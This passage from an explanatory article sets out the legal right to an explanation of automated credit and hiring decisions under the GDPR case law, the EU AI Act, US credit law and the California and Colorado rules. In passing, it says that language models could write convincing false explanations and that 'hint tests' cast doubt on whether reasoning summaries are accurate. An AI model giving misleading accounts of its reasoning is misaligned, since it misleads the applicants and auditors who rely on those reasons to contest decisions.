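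An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company give CK the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each of her details, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also give her scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the company could not use the system's complexity as a reason to withhold an explanation. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different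 data would have changed the result, but it did not make this a general requirement.

One company refused CK and another supplied her score, so each could have passed responsibility to the other. An earlier ruling largely prevents this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

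The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the proposal.

### The AI Act's right and its missing cases

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right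 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so a fully automated loan refusal would normally fall under the GDPR instead.

The EU AI Act (2024) is less clear about how much the system must contribute to a decision. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, but recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on it. A loan officer's decision based on both a score and an interview might fall within the article's wording but outside the recital's.

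Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply to credit and hiring systems from 2 December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

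A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 today would have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before the classification rules apply. A court might accept that argument because the act already lists high-risk uses, but it is an uncertain basis for a claim. Official guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact were still pending in June 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP.

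### Reasons for a credit refusal

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require this whether a loan officer or a language model makes the decision. As the trade association America's Credit Unions explains, a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed credit score.

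In its commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to give the principal reasons for denying credit and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant in the earlier example might therefore learn that income and debt mattered, but not that 5,000 more in income would have been enough.

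The rule is stricter about accuracy. If a lender counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies, the CFPB wants it to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) applied the same principle to AI. A lender could tick a reason on a sample form only if it accurately and specifically identified why the system had refused the loan.

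An earlier circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), dealt with algorithms so complex that lenders could not identify the reasons for their decisions. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, but the legal duty to give reasons remained. The CFPB also revised Regulation B with effect from July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes, which concern indirect discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes rather than the duty to give reasons.

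### California and Colorado

From 1 January 2027, California businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must tell consumers beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and give them access to information about its use, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Significant decisions include those about jobs, housing and credit. The information consumers can access covers the technology's logic and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert.

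California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A business can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision, according to the law firm Manatt. An employee who approves every recommendation unread would not qualify, but a consumer who receives only the refusal would have trouble finding out that this had happened.

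Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the law's new duties took effect. The replacement covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so a decision can still be covered when a human is involved. The new law's consumer protections apply to adverse outcomes, which include materially worse prices or other terms, such as a higher interest rate, as well as outright refusals, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

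According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the organisation has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The consumer can also ask to correct false personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. These duties may start late. Skadden says the start date depends on when the attorney general finishes the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, could delay them.

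### Chatbot answers and reasoning traces

None of these duties apply to an everyday chatbot answer. Since August 2026, chatbot providers in the EU have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), but providers don't have to explain what the chatbot writes. The sales manager therefore has no legal right to learn why the agent chose fiscal quarters.

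The legal requirements change if someone uses a chatbot's answer to make a decision about another person. Suppose a large landlord gives a chatbot 50 rental applications and follows its ranking. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding*, the ranking could itself be an automated decision, and the rejected applicants could ask for an explanation. In Colorado, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes tools that summarise information for human review, unless they produce a ranking, recommendation or similar output that materially influences the decision. Asking the chatbot to summarise the applications would probably fall outside the law, but asking it to choose the best five could fall within it.

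A bank's chatbot could trigger the American duty by accident. According to the CFPB, a lender has refused an application if it tells a customer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. If the bank's chatbot evaluated the customer's details and gave that reply, the bank might have to give the customer a proper notice, even if the customer thought they were only enquiring.

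A raw reasoning trace would be a poor way to meet any of these duties. The Court of Justice ruled out a detailed description of every step, which is often what a long trace is. An American applicant needs a few main reasons. Article 86 also requires an account of the AI system's role in the organisation's procedure, which may include a human review after the model finished its trace.

A reasoning summary comes closer to meeting the legal requirement because it is short, but the law also requires accuracy, and the hint tests cast doubt on whether the summary would be accurate. If a court wanted to compare the summary with the original reasoning, a lender using a closed model would not have the original to hand over.

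Lenders can avoid most of this difficulty by using the language model only to extract the income and debts from the applicant's documents and ask the applicant to confirm or correct them. A fixed rule like the one above could then make the decision. The lender could calculate the main reasons and the counterfactuals exactly, much as MYCIN could print the rule it was using.

### The argument for a right to explanation

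The judgment in CK's case rests on an argument that also makes sense outside European law:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it.
3. Anyone who must let people contest a decision must also give them what they need to do so.
4. Whoever makes such a decision therefore owes the people it affects the reasons.

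The opening premise can apply to phone contracts as well as welfare benefits, even though private companies are generally free to turn customers away. A company that promises to judge customers by their credit records has no good reason to defend a refusal based on somebody else's record, and anti-discrimination law forbids some grounds altogether. The premise requires only that people have a fair chance to challenge errors and unlawful reasons, not that everyone has a right to a phone contract.

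Human review and checks by a regulator are useful, but applicants still need reasons. A human reviewer who sees the same wrong income may refuse the loan again. A regulator could compare thousands of decisions and find a penalty for living in a certain district, which no single applicant could detect from one refusal, but its statistics won't show that this applicant earns 45,000. Only the applicant knows that, and a reason lets them see that it matters. The argument therefore supports reasons specific enough to expose a mistake, but it does not require an organisation to publish its whole formula.

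Companies object that even limited reasons can reveal trade secrets, and the loan example shows that this worry is legitimate. One counterfactual reveals much less than all three, but an applicant who learns all three (5,000 more income, 2,500 less debt or two more years in the job) can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 4 to 5, because each change closes the same gap.

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure is a reasonable compromise on paper, but it is slow. The Austrian decision in CK's favour dates from October 2019, and the Court ruled more than five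 years later.

Another objection is that people will game a system once they know its reasons. Some of what looks like gaming makes applicants more able to repay, such as paying off 2,500 of debt to get a loan. Others may lie about their income, but the lender can check a payslip. The objection is stronger when a system relies on something trivial that happens to predict repayment, such as an applicant's choice of email provider. Applicants could switch provider in minutes and the prediction would stop working, but that also makes it a weak reason for refusing anyone a loan.

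Explanations are harder to protect against gaming in fraud detection, because telling a fraudster which pattern of payments exposed them helps them avoid detection next time. But an innocent customer whose account the bank has blocked still needs a way to contest the decision. The law can limit what that customer learns without ending the right to an explanation. The GDPR allows necessary and proportionate restrictions, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act allows exceptions under other laws. An independent authority could examine the full reasons while the customer receives only enough information to dispute the facts.

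For language models, the most serious objection to a right to explanation is that it may produce misleading explanations. CK received an explanation that apparently contradicted the assessment used to refuse her. A model could write a far more convincing false explanation, and because clear individual reasons make decisions seem fairer, some people might drop a justified complaint. For them, a false explanation could be worse than a refusal with no explanation, which would at least leave them suspicious.

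The legal standards address part of this objection by requiring the real reasons. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual assessment if that differed from the score it gave CK. But an applicant usually cannot tell whether a plausible reason is true, so someone with access to the system has to test it. An auditor could rerun refused applications with the stated problem removed. If a bank cites debt and the system still refuses the same applicant with no debt, debt was not enough to explain the refusal. A bank that cannot give reasons that pass such tests has good grounds to use a simpler system for the decision.
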